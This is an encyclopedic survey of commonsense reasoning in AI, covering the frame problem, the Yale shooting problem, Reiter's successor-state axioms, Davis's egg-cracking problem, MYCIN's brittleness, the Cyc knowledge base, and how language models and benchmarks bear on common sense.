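# Commonsense Failures in AI Systems and Progress Toward Autonomous General Agents

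## Common sense and general agents: the basic ideas

Common sense is one of the oldest research topics in artificial intelligence (AI). One of the first papers on AI was "Programs with Common Sense" (1958) by John McCarthy, who gave the field its name. *Commonsense knowledge* is what nearly every adult knows about objects, people, time and purposes, and therefore rarely states. *Commonsense reasoning* is the use of that knowledge to reach sensible conclusions in ordinary situations, including new ones. In *Automating Common Sense*, the opening chapter of his 1990 textbook, the computer scientist Ernest Davis similarly distinguishes between what every schoolchild knows about the world and the methods for drawing obvious inferences from that knowledge.

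Someone who leaves her keys in a coat pocket and lends the coat to a friend uses common sense to work out where the keys are, because an object's contents move with it. A host whose guest glances at the clock and mentions an early train understands that the guest would like to leave. A person who agrees to post a birthday card "when you get a chance" knows to post it in time for the birthday, even though nobody mentioned a deadline. An unstated condition that determines the right answer, like this deadline, is a *hidden constraint*.

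AI systems have done well at Go and at diagnosing infectious diseases, but they have also mistaken buses for ostriches.

### Why the problem is hard

Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a review of work on common sense in 2015 in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal. They concluded that no single technique would be adequate, and that a solution would probably require both new techniques and better integration of existing ones. They repeat this in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*. Three features of common sense largely explain their conclusion.

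People rarely write commonsense knowledge down. In TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?*, Ronald Brachman, a computer scientist who has worked on AI since the 1970s, says that when researchers interview people about how they do something, the people leave out that humans breathe, that dropped objects fall and that hard surfaces hold things up. Researchers can add the missing facts by hand, but then they have to decide how general each one should be. A nail leaves a hole in a plank, a knife leaves one in honey for about a second, and a needle passes through a woollen sock without leaving a real hole. It is hard to phrase a rule that covers all three cases, and writing a separate rule for each material would be endless.

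Commonsense conclusions are also *defeasible*, meaning that people draw them by default and withdraw them when new facts count against them. For example, someone might conclude that the baker's is open because it is Tuesday morning, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that it is New Year's Day. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because whatever follows from a set of premises Γ still follows when someone adds a premise ψ (if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊢ φ). Logicians have devised "non-monotonic" systems that give up this property. But a program that reasons by defaults must then settle which default yields when two of them conflict, and it must do so without examining every fact that might matter. The frame problem, a closely related difficulty, is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact.

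Events that are individually rare can be common taken together, a pattern that statisticians call a long tail. Hector Levesque, Brachman's long-time collaborator, likes the example of a squirrel that comes to the side of the road holding a thimble. A driver would see at once that it is harmless and drive on, though neither she nor anyone she knows will ever see such a thing again. Yet Brachman says that people probably meet something they have never seen before almost every day on the way to work. To see how this could happen, suppose that a person meets each kind of odd event once in eighty years, or about once in 29,000 days. Nobody knows how many kinds there are, but if there were 29,000, independent of one another, a person would meet one a day on average and have about a 63 per cent chance of meeting at least one on a given day.

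A few of those rare events may also matter a great deal. Levesque gives an extreme example in *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, a book excerpt published in Nautilus. Someone estimates the average of a trillion numbers from a sample. Most of the numbers are tiny, but about one in a thousand is near a million, one in a million is near ten billion, and one in a billion is near 100 trillion. Each group is a thousand times rarer than the one before, but its members are about ten thousand times larger, so it adds ten times as much to the average: roughly 1,000, then 10,000, then 100,000. After nearly a million draws, the sampler is ready to announce an average of 1,000. After a billion draws, the estimate seems steady at 10,000 but is still wrong by a factor of ten. Levesque presents the numbers as imaginary, and there is no particular reason to think that surprises on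 a road or in a kitchen follow this distribution. But the example shows that a long, steady record need not put any limit on what could still turn up.

### Narrow systems, agents and general agents

A *narrow system* performs well only on the task it was built or trained for. Brachman and Levesque (2021) write in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* that most of AI's great successes are narrow systems. They use the familiar term "brittleness" for how these systems fail just outside their expertise, giving an unreasonable result or none at all.

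An *agent* pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and observing their results. An agent need not be general. A chess program that plays a whole game is an agent, but a very narrow one. A program that answers single questions on any subject has great range but pursues no goal, so it is not an agent. Brachman and Levesque make a related point about programs that derive conclusions from stored everyday facts, which they call "fact calculators". The user picks the question, has the goal and decides what to do with the answer, so the program uses commonsense knowledge but does not act on it.

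A *general agent* is an agent that can take on many kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, with little human help. Range and independence are both matters of degree, and a system may improve in one without improving in the other. One common measure, the *time horizon*, mainly reflects independence. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The term "general agent" is more modest than "artificial general intelligence", for which researchers have competing definitions.

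### The argument from the unforeseen

In *Machines Like Us* (2022), Brachman and Levesque explain why an agent needs common sense even if its developers can train it thoroughly for its job. They treat common sense as the ability to effectively use ordinary knowledge gained from experience to achieve ordinary practical goals. Knowing many facts is not enough, because the right ones have to come to mind at the right time and change what the agent does.

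Their recurring example is a problem on a drive to a shop that skill at keeping in lane does not help solve. The car stops at a traffic light that is still red after five minutes. The signal may be broken, in which case the driver should turn round and cross at the next junction. But if it is the Fourth of July and a marching band is approaching, it is more likely that a parade has closed the street. The next junction may be closed too, so the driver should look for a route that does not cross the parade or settle for a different shop.

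The argument for common sense is that a system working unsupervised in the open world will eventually meet a situation that its training examples did not contain. Its fixed rules will not cover the situation either, because they were written beforehand and, as Levesque remarks in TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, nobody can anticipate everything that will happen and put it in a manual. The system must still do something, and even stopping has consequences. To choose well, it needs to use knowledge of the things and people around it and of the purpose of its task. Brachman and Levesque conclude that nobody should deploy a supposedly autonomous system that lacks common sense.

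Brachman and Levesque accept that some systems don't need common sense. TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem* (2022) quotes a passage from their book granting that it "really adds nothing to the mix" for a program that only ever meets chessboards and only has to win. People don't use common sense all the time either. Most of a day is routine, and on Brachman and Levesque's account, people turn to common sense first when a routine breaks, then to slower and more careful analysis if the quick answer fails.

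The argument is weakest where it moves from "the training examples did not contain this case" to "training gives no guidance". A system that has learned what squirrels are like may respond correctly to a squirrel with a thimble, even if it has never met that combination. Brachman and Levesque reply that expertise drawn from samples of the past cannot suffice, because too many different things might happen. Their argument shows that an autonomous system needs some way of coping with the unforeseen, but it does not show that learning from enough varied material cannot supply one. Whether it can is still in dispute, and has to be settled by looking at what trained systems do.

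A developer could also keep a person on call. Brachman notes that many robots for disaster sites still have a tether that lets a human see what the robot sees and control it. This is a good way to deal with the danger, but it makes the robot less autonomous.

As a remedy, Brachman and Levesque propose that programs store everyday knowledge as explicit symbols and reason by manipulating them, though Brachman stresses that this is a hypothesis which may turn out to be false. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist who reviewed their book for the journal *Prometheus*, admires its account of knowledge but finds its reasoning procedures inadequate. Any surprise has an unlimited number of possible explanations. Without probabilities, he argues, a programmer needs explicit rules to choose between every pair of competing explanations under every condition of the world, and the number of rules becomes astronomical.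 (Ten yes-or-no conditions already allow 1,024 combinations.) With probability theory, one rule is enough to rank the explanations. Suppose that a broken signal is ten times as likely as a parade on an average day, but that a driver is a thousand times as likely to hear a marching band if there is a parade as if the signal is broken. Hearing the band then moves the odds from ten to one against the parade to a hundred to one in its favour. Kautz's objection concerns how programs reason. They would still need everyday knowledge, such as that parades close streets and that bands march in them.

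### Language models, reasoning models and harnesses

Most of the recent systems in this debate contain a *language model*, a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train the model on a very large body of text by adjusting its internal numbers so that the tokens that really came next receive higher probabilities. In symbols, they minimise the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. They usually train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its output. To answer a question, the model produces a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. How this training affects common sense is not obvious. Writers seldom state that a dropped glass falls, but they often tell of someone who drops a glass and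 fetches a broom, and a model that predicts such stories well must somehow reflect the regularity behind them. Davis and Marcus, judging the models available around the end of 2024, call it unrealistic to hope that reliable common sense will emerge from large amounts of data alone, and they predict that agents will not work well until there is major progress on common sense.

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers often train it by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can use the written steps to break a problem into parts and revise an earlier step that looks wrong. The steps add no new observations, however, and if the hidden constraint never appears among them, the model keeps working on the wrong problem however many steps it writes.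 Observations come from the *harness*, the software that supplies the model's input and carries out its actions. In a typical harness, the model writes a command, the software executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. The harness may also store notes outside the model, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent of this kind consists of a model and a harness. Either may account for a better result, so anyone who compares two models should give them the same harness or say that the harnesses differ.

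### How a benchmark can mislead

In their 2015 review, Davis and Marcus also called for more benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and researchers have since built many. A high score can mislead in at least two ways. A *shortcut* is a surface cue that usually predicts the right answer but sometimes points to a wrong one. If most questions in a set that mention rain have "take an umbrella" as their answer, a system can score well by linking the two phrases, and it will then recommend an umbrella to someone who is watching the rain from bed. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data, so that the score partly measures recall. Fresh questions guard against contamination but not against shortcuts, since the same writers may well repeat the cue in the new set. A better check for shortcuts is to ask questions in pairs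 that differ only in the hidden constraint. *Selectivity* is how far a model's choice changes when that constraint is removed, and a model that gives the same answer both times was not relying on it. A wrong answer key or an ambiguous question can also make a system look worse than it is.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on such mistakes and classifies them by type of reasoning and type of failure. Embodied reasoning depends on interaction with a physical environment. Non-embodied reasoning may be informal, as in everyday and social judgement, or formal, as in logic, mathematics and computer code. Common sense falls mostly under the embodied and informal headings. A failure is fundamental if it stems from the design of language models and appears across many tasks, and it is an application-specific limitation if it is confined to one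 domain. A robustness failure occurs when a model seems to perform adequately but fails after small changes to the task, such as reordering the options of a multiple-choice question or renaming the characters in a maths word problem. Song and colleagues often apply two of these labels to the same mistake.

Calling a failure "fundamental", or intrinsic to a design, implies that more training of the same design will not remove it. A list of failures observed in particular models cannot establish that, so the label calls for some caution. Much of the survey's evidence comes from models such as GPT-4, o1 and o3-mini, which newer ones have since replaced. The survey's categories may well stay useful longer than its conclusions about what language models cannot do.

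## The Yale shooting problem: common sense written as logic

### From the desk to the airport

The first plan for giving computers common sense was to write everyday knowledge as logical formulas and let a program deduce what to do. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, used the example of someone sitting at his desk at home who wants to go to the airport. His car is at home too, so he should walk to the car and drive. *Getting to the Airport*, a study of the problem written some forty years later by Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues, lists the formulas that McCarthy thought a program would need. Several give locations, such as at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home) and at(airport, county). Another makes the relation transitive, so that a person at the desk is also at home. The rest state that the home is "walkable", that the county is "drivable", and that going to a place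 puts one there. From these the program was to deduce do(go(desk, car, walking)), and the deduction would start the action.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, replied that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He did not see how "walk to your car" could follow from the premises by sound deduction, since the traveller might call a taxi or cancel the flight. He also complained that the example left out time, although the right plan depends on when the plane leaves and how fast the car goes. His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would have to choose as premises the few that bear on the journey. He doubted that any program could sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones for an arbitrary problem.

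McCarthy answered that he had meant the example as an aid to thinking about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem. He agreed that a useful model would have to be more complex, but maintained that the conceptual difficulties already arise in small examples and that solving them there would make the complexity easy to add. Logicians did go on to find a serious difficulty in a very small example, but adding the complexity afterwards was not easy.

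### What an action leaves unchanged

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty in a notation called the situation calculus. A *situation* is a stretch of time during which no fact changes. A *fluent* is a fact that can change from one situation to the next, such as whether the car is at home. Holds(f, s) means that fluent f is true in situation s, and Result(a, s) is the situation that follows when someone does action a in s.

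Writing down what an action changes is easy. For example, an axiom can state that John is awake after he wakes up. But if he then eats breakfast, the axioms do not determine whether he is still awake, because classical logic leaves open every fact that does not follow from the premises or contradict them. The traveller has the same problem, since the axioms do not guarantee that the car is still at home when he has walked to it.

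The obvious remedy is to add *frame axioms*, each stating that a certain action leaves a certain fluent unchanged. Each pair of action and fluent needs two, one for a true fluent that stays true and one for a false fluent that stays false, so A actions and F fluents need about 2 × A × F axioms. A world with three actions (load, wait and shoot) and two fluents (the gun is loaded, the victim is alive) gives twelve. Two of these are false, because loading does not leave an empty gun empty and shooting does not leave a loaded gun loaded. Another needs a condition, because shooting leaves a living person alive only if the gun is empty. Describing what the actions do change takes only three axioms. Adding a fluent for whether it is raining, which none of the actions affects, requires six more frame axioms. The frame problem is that so many of these axioms are needed. With 100 actions and 1,000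 fluents, the total is about 200,000, even if each action changes only two or three things.

### Load, wait, shoot

McCarthy later proposed to replace all the frame axioms with a single default, which is that facts persist unless something abnormal happens:

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, Result(a, s))

Here Ab(f, a, s) means that something about doing a in s stops f from being true. McCarthy used *circumscription* to keep abnormalities rare. A *model* is a complete state of affairs in which all the axioms are true, and circumscription uses only the minimal models, those whose abnormalities cannot be cut down to a smaller set. A program may then conclude whatever is true in all of them. This is a form of defeasible inference, since a new axiom can change which models are minimal.

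Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the idea on an example small enough to work through by hand. Both were at Yale, which gave the problem its name, and McDermott had helped to invent one of the logics that they tested. They expanded the work in a journal article of 1987, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*. Besides the persistence default, their theory has three axioms:

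1. The victim is alive in the initial situation, S₀.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting makes the victim dead, and Ab(alive, shoot, s) is true.

Someone loads the gun, waits and then shoots. These actions lead to situations S₁, S₂ and S₃, respectively. Readers expect the victim to be dead in S₃.

Every history the axioms allow contains at least one abnormality. Under axiom 2, the gun is loaded in S₁. If it is still loaded in S₂, axiom 3 makes the shooting abnormal with respect to the victim's being alive. If it is not, the waiting was abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. One abnormality is enough in either case, so there are two minimal models.

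| Situation | Expected model | Unexpected model |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | alive | alive |
| S₁, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | Ab(alive, shoot, S₂) | Ab(loaded, wait, S₁) |

In the unexpected model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so circumscription keeps both. Counting abnormalities would not help either, because each model has one. A program may therefore conclude only what is true in both models. It can deduce that the victim is alive in S₂, but about S₃ only that the victim is alive or dead.

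The unexpected model comes from reasoning backwards in time. If we first assume that the shot is normal, the victim survives, so by axiom 3 the gun cannot have been loaded in S₂. It was loaded in S₁, so it must have stopped being loaded during the wait. Each step is valid. McCarthy's default requires a program to assume normality wherever it can, but not to start with the earliest event.

Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Raymond Reiter's default logic and in the logic that McDermott had designed with Jon Doyle. Changing how they represented time made no difference. Researchers already knew that defaults could conflict. In a well-known example, Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, which leaves open whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. It seems right to conclude nothing in that case. The shooting problem has only one default, which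 conflicts with itself, yet people have no doubt about the answer.

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer here, because the death comes later than the unloading, but it fails in other cases. Hanks and McDermott point out that if several years pass between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded. The preference also implies that a car parked at nine and found missing at five was stolen just before five. Hanks and McDermott had a more general complaint too. Circumscription was meant to be a simple addition to logic that would suit every problem. If each kind of problem needs its own preference among models, the real theory of commonsense reasoning consists of those preferences, and the logic only expresses them.

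### Reiter's solution

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, offered what his subtitle calls "a simple solution (sometimes)". It drops abnormality and returns to classical logic. For each fluent the author writes one *successor-state axiom*, which gives the exact conditions under which the fluent is true after any action:

Holds(f, Result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ [Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)]

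In this formula γ⁺ covers every way for an action to make f true, and γ⁻ covers every way for one to make it false. In words, a fact holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. The two fluents of the shooting problem then have these axioms:

Holds(loaded, Result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ [Holds(loaded, s) ∧ a ≠ shoot]

Holds(alive, Result(a, s)) ↔ Holds(alive, s) ∧ ¬[a = shoot ∧ Holds(loaded, s)]

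(In Hanks and McDermott's version, the gun stays loaded after it is fired. The first axiom corrects this without affecting the puzzle.) After the loading, in S₁, the gun is loaded and the victim is alive. Waiting is not shooting, so the gun is still loaded in S₂ by the first axiom, and the victim is still alive by the second. The gun is therefore loaded when it is fired, and by the second axiom the victim is not alive in S₃. In the unexpected model, the gun is loaded in S₁ but not in S₂, with only a wait in between. This contradicts the first axiom, so it is no longer a model. The world with 1,000 fluents now needs 1,000 successor-state axioms instead of about 200,000 frame axioms, although an axiom is longer if many actions affect its fluent.

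Reiter's solution assumes that the axioms list every cause of change. The "if and only if" rules out any other cause, so if a thief can empty the gun during the wait, the axiom for "loaded" is false and somebody has to rewrite it. A program that is told about the thief cannot simply withdraw its conclusion, as a person would. In effect, Reiter replaced a default rule in the logic with the judgement of whoever writes the axioms.

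The underlying notation also has limits. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in their lecture slides, *KR & R*, that the basic situation calculus allows only known actions, one at a time. It cannot express how long an action takes or describe a continuous action, such as pushing an object from A to B.

Lifschitz and colleagues report that Reiter's earlier solution in default logic turned out to work once researchers had formulated the other axioms properly. Hanks and McDermott had therefore gone too far in concluding that the older logics were inherently unable to represent this kind of reasoning. For the airport example, Lifschitz and colleagues used a language in which a fluent, such as the car's location, stays the same unless something causes it to change. Under such a rule, the gun stays loaded because waiting does not cause any change.

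Their program, the Causal Calculator, found McCarthy's two-step plan in 0.08 seconds. It translates the description into propositional logic and searches for a possible history that ends with the traveller at the airport, so it does not deduce the plan from the premises. Lifschitz and colleagues accept Bar-Hillel's point here and compare a plan to one solution of an equation that may have several. They also had to state that the car is too big to fit in the immediate neighbourhood of the desk, which helps to explain why nobody can drive from the airport straight back to his desk.

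### Side effects, preconditions and relevance

Many actions have side effects. Someone who drives to the airport also moves the car, the coat on the back seat and the keys in the coat pocket. In Reiter's scheme, the axiom for the location of the keys would have to mention every action that moves the coat and every action that moves the car. Logicians call the problem of accounting for such side effects the *ramification problem*. They made good progress on it in the 1990s, largely by adding general laws to the list of causes. In the airport theory, for example, anything at one place is also at every larger place that contains it, so the program can work out the indirect effects.

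The *qualification problem* is that an action has an endless list of preconditions. The traveller can drive only if the car has fuel, the battery works, nobody has blocked the driveway, and so on. In the language that Lifschitz and colleagues used, an action is possible unless there is evidence against it, so its user doesn't have to list every precondition but still has to write down what could prevent the action.

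Hayes made the same point about the shooting problem in a set of puzzles that Miller and Morgenstern collected for researchers in *Problem Page*. The villain loads a gun, heats a branding iron until it is red-hot, or fills a small earthenware cup with a volatile poison. Before he uses the object on a turkey called Fred, one of six things happens to it: it sits undisturbed for five minutes, spends five minutes at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit, spends two years in a safe, spends two years on a table in a public place, is dipped in a bucket of water and dried, or is put in a ten-ton stamping mill. Most adults have an opinion about nearly all of the eighteen cases. After two years in a safe, the gun is probably still loaded but the iron has certainly gone cold, so a single "wait" action that never changes anything cannot give both answers.

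Researchers made the least progress on Bar-Hillel's question about relevance. Lifschitz and colleagues chose the premises for the airport problem by hand, and they concede that AI researchers had "about as little to say on this subject as they did in 1959".

Two philosophers made relevance central to their accounts of the frame problem. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. A third robot, built to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still listing the thousands of things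 it should ignore when its bomb goes off.

Jerry Fodor attacked the assumption that most facts stay the same when an action occurs. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. Switching on the refrigerator turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so one small action changes an enormous number of facts. Whether an action changes little therefore depends on which facts one chooses to represent. Logicians can reply that this is a different problem, since Reiter's axioms show how to state what stays the same once somebody has chosen the fluents. But an autonomous agent would have to choose them itself. Recent papers have likened the car wash question, a later case, to the frame problem.

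### The cost of cracking an egg

In 1997 Ernest Davis proposed a problem to test how far these methods extend beyond toy examples. A cook strikes a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, holds it over the bowl and pulls the halves of the shell apart with his fingers. The contents fall into the bowl with the yolk unbroken. The task is to characterise this formally, along with a list of variations. What happens if the cook brings the egg down very fast, or lays it in the bowl and presses steadily? What if the bowl is upside down, smaller than the egg, or made of loose-leaf paper? What if he tries it with a hard-boiled egg or a coconut?

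The variations are meant to expose theories that fit only one story. McCarthy used *elaboration tolerance* to mean a theory's ability to cover variants of the problem its author had in mind. Miller and Morgenstern also want the core of a solution to be reusable for other problems.

Leora Morgenstern published her own solution in *Studia Logica* in 2001, in a 52-page paper. Its abstract calls the set of axioms "mid-sized". The set is larger than the one for the Yale shooting problem, but much smaller than Cyc, a huge collection of hand-written everyday knowledge. Cracking an egg takes so many axioms because a single hand movement involves many kinds of knowledge. In *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, Johnston and Williams (2007) list shape, solids, liquids, viscosity, cracking, gravity and containment among the topics that a good treatment may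 need. They report that Morgenstern reflected on how hard it is to describe in logic how a liquid flows from an egg into a bowl.

Vladimir Lifschitz and Murray Shanahan produced logical treatments as well. In *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, Shanahan complains that most researchers in the field invent new logics and study their properties but make little effort to show that these logics can express common sense. He also asks how a robot could give the symbols in such a theory their meaning, which matters because a robot that cannot tell when an egg has cracked can make little use of an axiom about cracked eggs.

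Johnston and Williams thought that logic was the wrong tool for much of this. In their program, Slick, an eggshell consists of 60 particles connected by 90 joins, which snap when they stretch too far. The developers supply simple rules for things such as momentum and gravity, and the program calculates what happens from moment to moment, so nobody has to write an axiom about how cracks spread. Each particle keeps its position unless a rule moves it, so the frame problem does not arise in its usual form. To get a chocolate egg, the user gives the shell the texture of chocolate and deletes the yolk and the white. There is little evidence for the approach, however. The main result is a simulated shell that cracks when it drops onto a table, and Johnston and Williams acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure how well a solution copes with variations. Slick also does not do any planning,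 so another program would have to plan and decide what is worth simulating.

*Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, a survey of the field, describes uneven progress. Researchers understand the representation of time very well, and it is the only area close to a solution. They have done a good deal of work on space, physics and everyday psychology, though much remains unknown. They have learned little about how to represent what people ordinarily know about living things and social institutions.

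## Cyc: common sense entered by hand

### A program for infections, not for patients

While logicians worked on small puzzles, other researchers built *expert systems*, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked for the patient's age, symptoms and laboratory results, then recommended a course of antibiotics. Each rule had a pattern and an action, which the program carried out when the pattern matched the facts in its database. McCarthy (1984) reports in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

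McCarthy then noted that the program's variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were missing in a sense, because MYCIN never compared one patient's infection with another's. If a doctor typed that the patient was dead, MYCIN printed "unrecognized response". If he typed that the patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that, because he also needs treatment for the diarrhoea.

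McCarthy called such programs brittle and said they usually give no sign of having reached their limits. He did not think this made MYCIN useless, because a physician would presumably know about the diarrhoea and look elsewhere for how to treat it. The program did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense. A program that planned for itself would need to know more. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, points out that MYCIN acts only by giving advice, so to plan, it would have to predict what the doctor would do with that advice.

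### Priming the pump

Douglas Lenat, then a computer scientist at Stanford, concluded in about 1983 that a lack of common sense was blocking progress in almost every branch of AI, as he later told an interviewer for WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994). In 1984 he started Cyc (from "encyclopedia") at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed in Austin, Texas.

Lenat hypothesized that the more a system knows, the more easily it learns. People would first have to enter a great deal of everyday knowledge by hand, a stage he compared to priming a pump. With enough of this knowledge, the system could partly understand a written sentence and ask for help with the rest. Later it would read without help, and once it had caught up with what people know, it would run its own experiments.

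The 1985 plan was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles, each of a different kind, and then about 30,000 more by copying and editing the first ones. The team estimated that this would take 150 person-years. It soon found that it also had to encode what the articles left out. One test pair was "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." An encyclopedia explains who the two men were, but not that the dead stay dead or why a general might mourn his enemy. In an example from Lenat (1995), Mary pours water into a kettle, and when it whistles she pours the water into her teacup. Japanese has separate words for cold and hot water, so a translator must know that the water was heated in between. Lenat maintained that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions.

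*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff found knowledge to enter. They took a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked how a reader knows whose head it is. Readers know that horses have heads, and that barns have roofs but no heads, so if "roof" replaced "head", they would take "its" to mean the barn's. The staff then made each fact as general as they could without making it false. "Different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts", but they could not extend this to everything objects have, because two objects can share an owner. Generalising saved a great deal of work. To cover every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, Cyc would have needed on the order of a hundred million statements such as "moose are not mice".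 Staff replaced them with one rule, which was to assume that two biological groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

### How Cyc draws a conclusion

The staff write assertions in a logical language called CycL. A short one reads:

(relationAllExists biologicalMother ChordataPhylum FemaleAnimal)

This means that for every chordate (a member of the group that includes all vertebrates) there is some female animal that is its biological mother. CycL makes clear that each animal may have a different mother. The form of an English sentence doesn't show this, since "every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same form even though all Swedes share a king but not a mother. CycL also allows statements about beliefs, plans and other statements.

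Suppose that someone sees his daughter take her first step, and the question is whether he is smiling. Cyc needs rules to the following effect:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
5. Learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy.
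6. Happy people smile.

The program assumes that the man is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Rules 1 and 2 imply that he loves his daughter, and rules 3 and 4 imply that he knows she has accomplished something significant. Rule 5 then implies that he is happy, and rule 6 that he smiles, which contradicts the assumption. Cyc can then print the chain of steps as its explanation.

Every step is valid, but the rules hold only by default, so Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument rather than a proof. They add that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and that long chains of usually true steps can lead to errors. If each of a hundred steps used a different rule, and each rule held independently 99 per cent of the time, all the rules would hold together only about 37 per cent of the time.

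Default rules can also conflict. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example, most residents of the Spanish city of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard from Vitoria, Cyc finds an argument for each language and prefers the argument for Basque because it is more specific. New information can still overturn this conclusion. Hanks and McDermott had complained that such preferences would end up containing the real theory of common sense. In Cyc, the preferences are themselves rules that the staff can inspect and change.

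Cyc resolves some contradictions by dividing its knowledge into contexts called *microtheories*, which must each be consistent but may contradict one another. For example, Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world context. A microtheory can inherit from broader ones, as Canadian professional hockey inherits from hockey and from Canadian sports. It also states shared assumptions once, so assertions about 2023 don't each have to specify the year. Cyc has about 10,000 named microtheories.

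Speed was a harder problem. One general theorem prover could in principle work on everything in CycL, but very slowly. The team therefore added special-purpose reasoners, about 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One of them stores chains of locations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of proving it link by link. Another only balances chemical equations. The general prover remained as a last resort until the team noticed that over a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. Lenat writes in a footnote that they "quietly turned the general theorem prover off" around 2013.

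This was sensible engineering, but it means Cyc can miss a conclusion that follows from its knowledge if none of the special reasoners can reach it in time. When a new application ran too slowly, the staff asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of steps, and often wrote another reasoner. People therefore had to supply many of the methods of reasoning as well as the facts.

### Size and cost

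| Year | Assertions | Effort and cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, forecast for a complete Cyc | at least 250,000 rules | at least 1,000 person-years |
| 1994 | about 1 million | not given |
| 2001–2002 | about 1.5 million | 600 person-years, $60 million |
| 2017 | about 24.5 million | about 2,000 person-years |
| 2025, retrospective total | about 30 million | 2,000 person-years, $200 million |

The assertion counts and the figure of 2,000 person-years come from Lenat or from Cycorp, which took over the project from MCC in the mid-1990s. Stanford Magazine published the 2002 cost figure. The last row comes from *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's 2025 critical history of the project, for which Liu collected every number the company had released. Both cost figures equal exactly $100,000 per person-year, so they may have been estimated from staff time rather than taken from the accounts.

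The later assertions may also differ in kind from the earlier ones. At 2,000 working hours a year, the first 1.5 million took about 48 minutes each, not far from the 80 minutes the team once estimated for a single rule. The next 23 million took about seven minutes each. Lenat and Marcus attribute the speedup to software tools and an online game, and say that a person still checked every axiom. Outsiders could not verify this, because Cycorp never released the whole knowledge base. It gave away a part called OpenCyc, whose last version (2012) had about 2.1 million facts, most of which only placed things in categories. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017.

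### An outsider's questions

Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, was one of the few independent experts to test Cyc by asking it questions, which he did in a short session in 1994. He later told Stanford Magazine that neither its knowledge nor its reasoning was as good as advertised. *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a 2001 mailing list post, calls his report "a pretty big black eye" for the project. Another contributor had suggested that if Pratt wanted objective measures of progress, he should create them himself. The post replies that Lenat should stop making claims he could not back up objectively. This seems right, since Lenat was making the claims and had access to the system.

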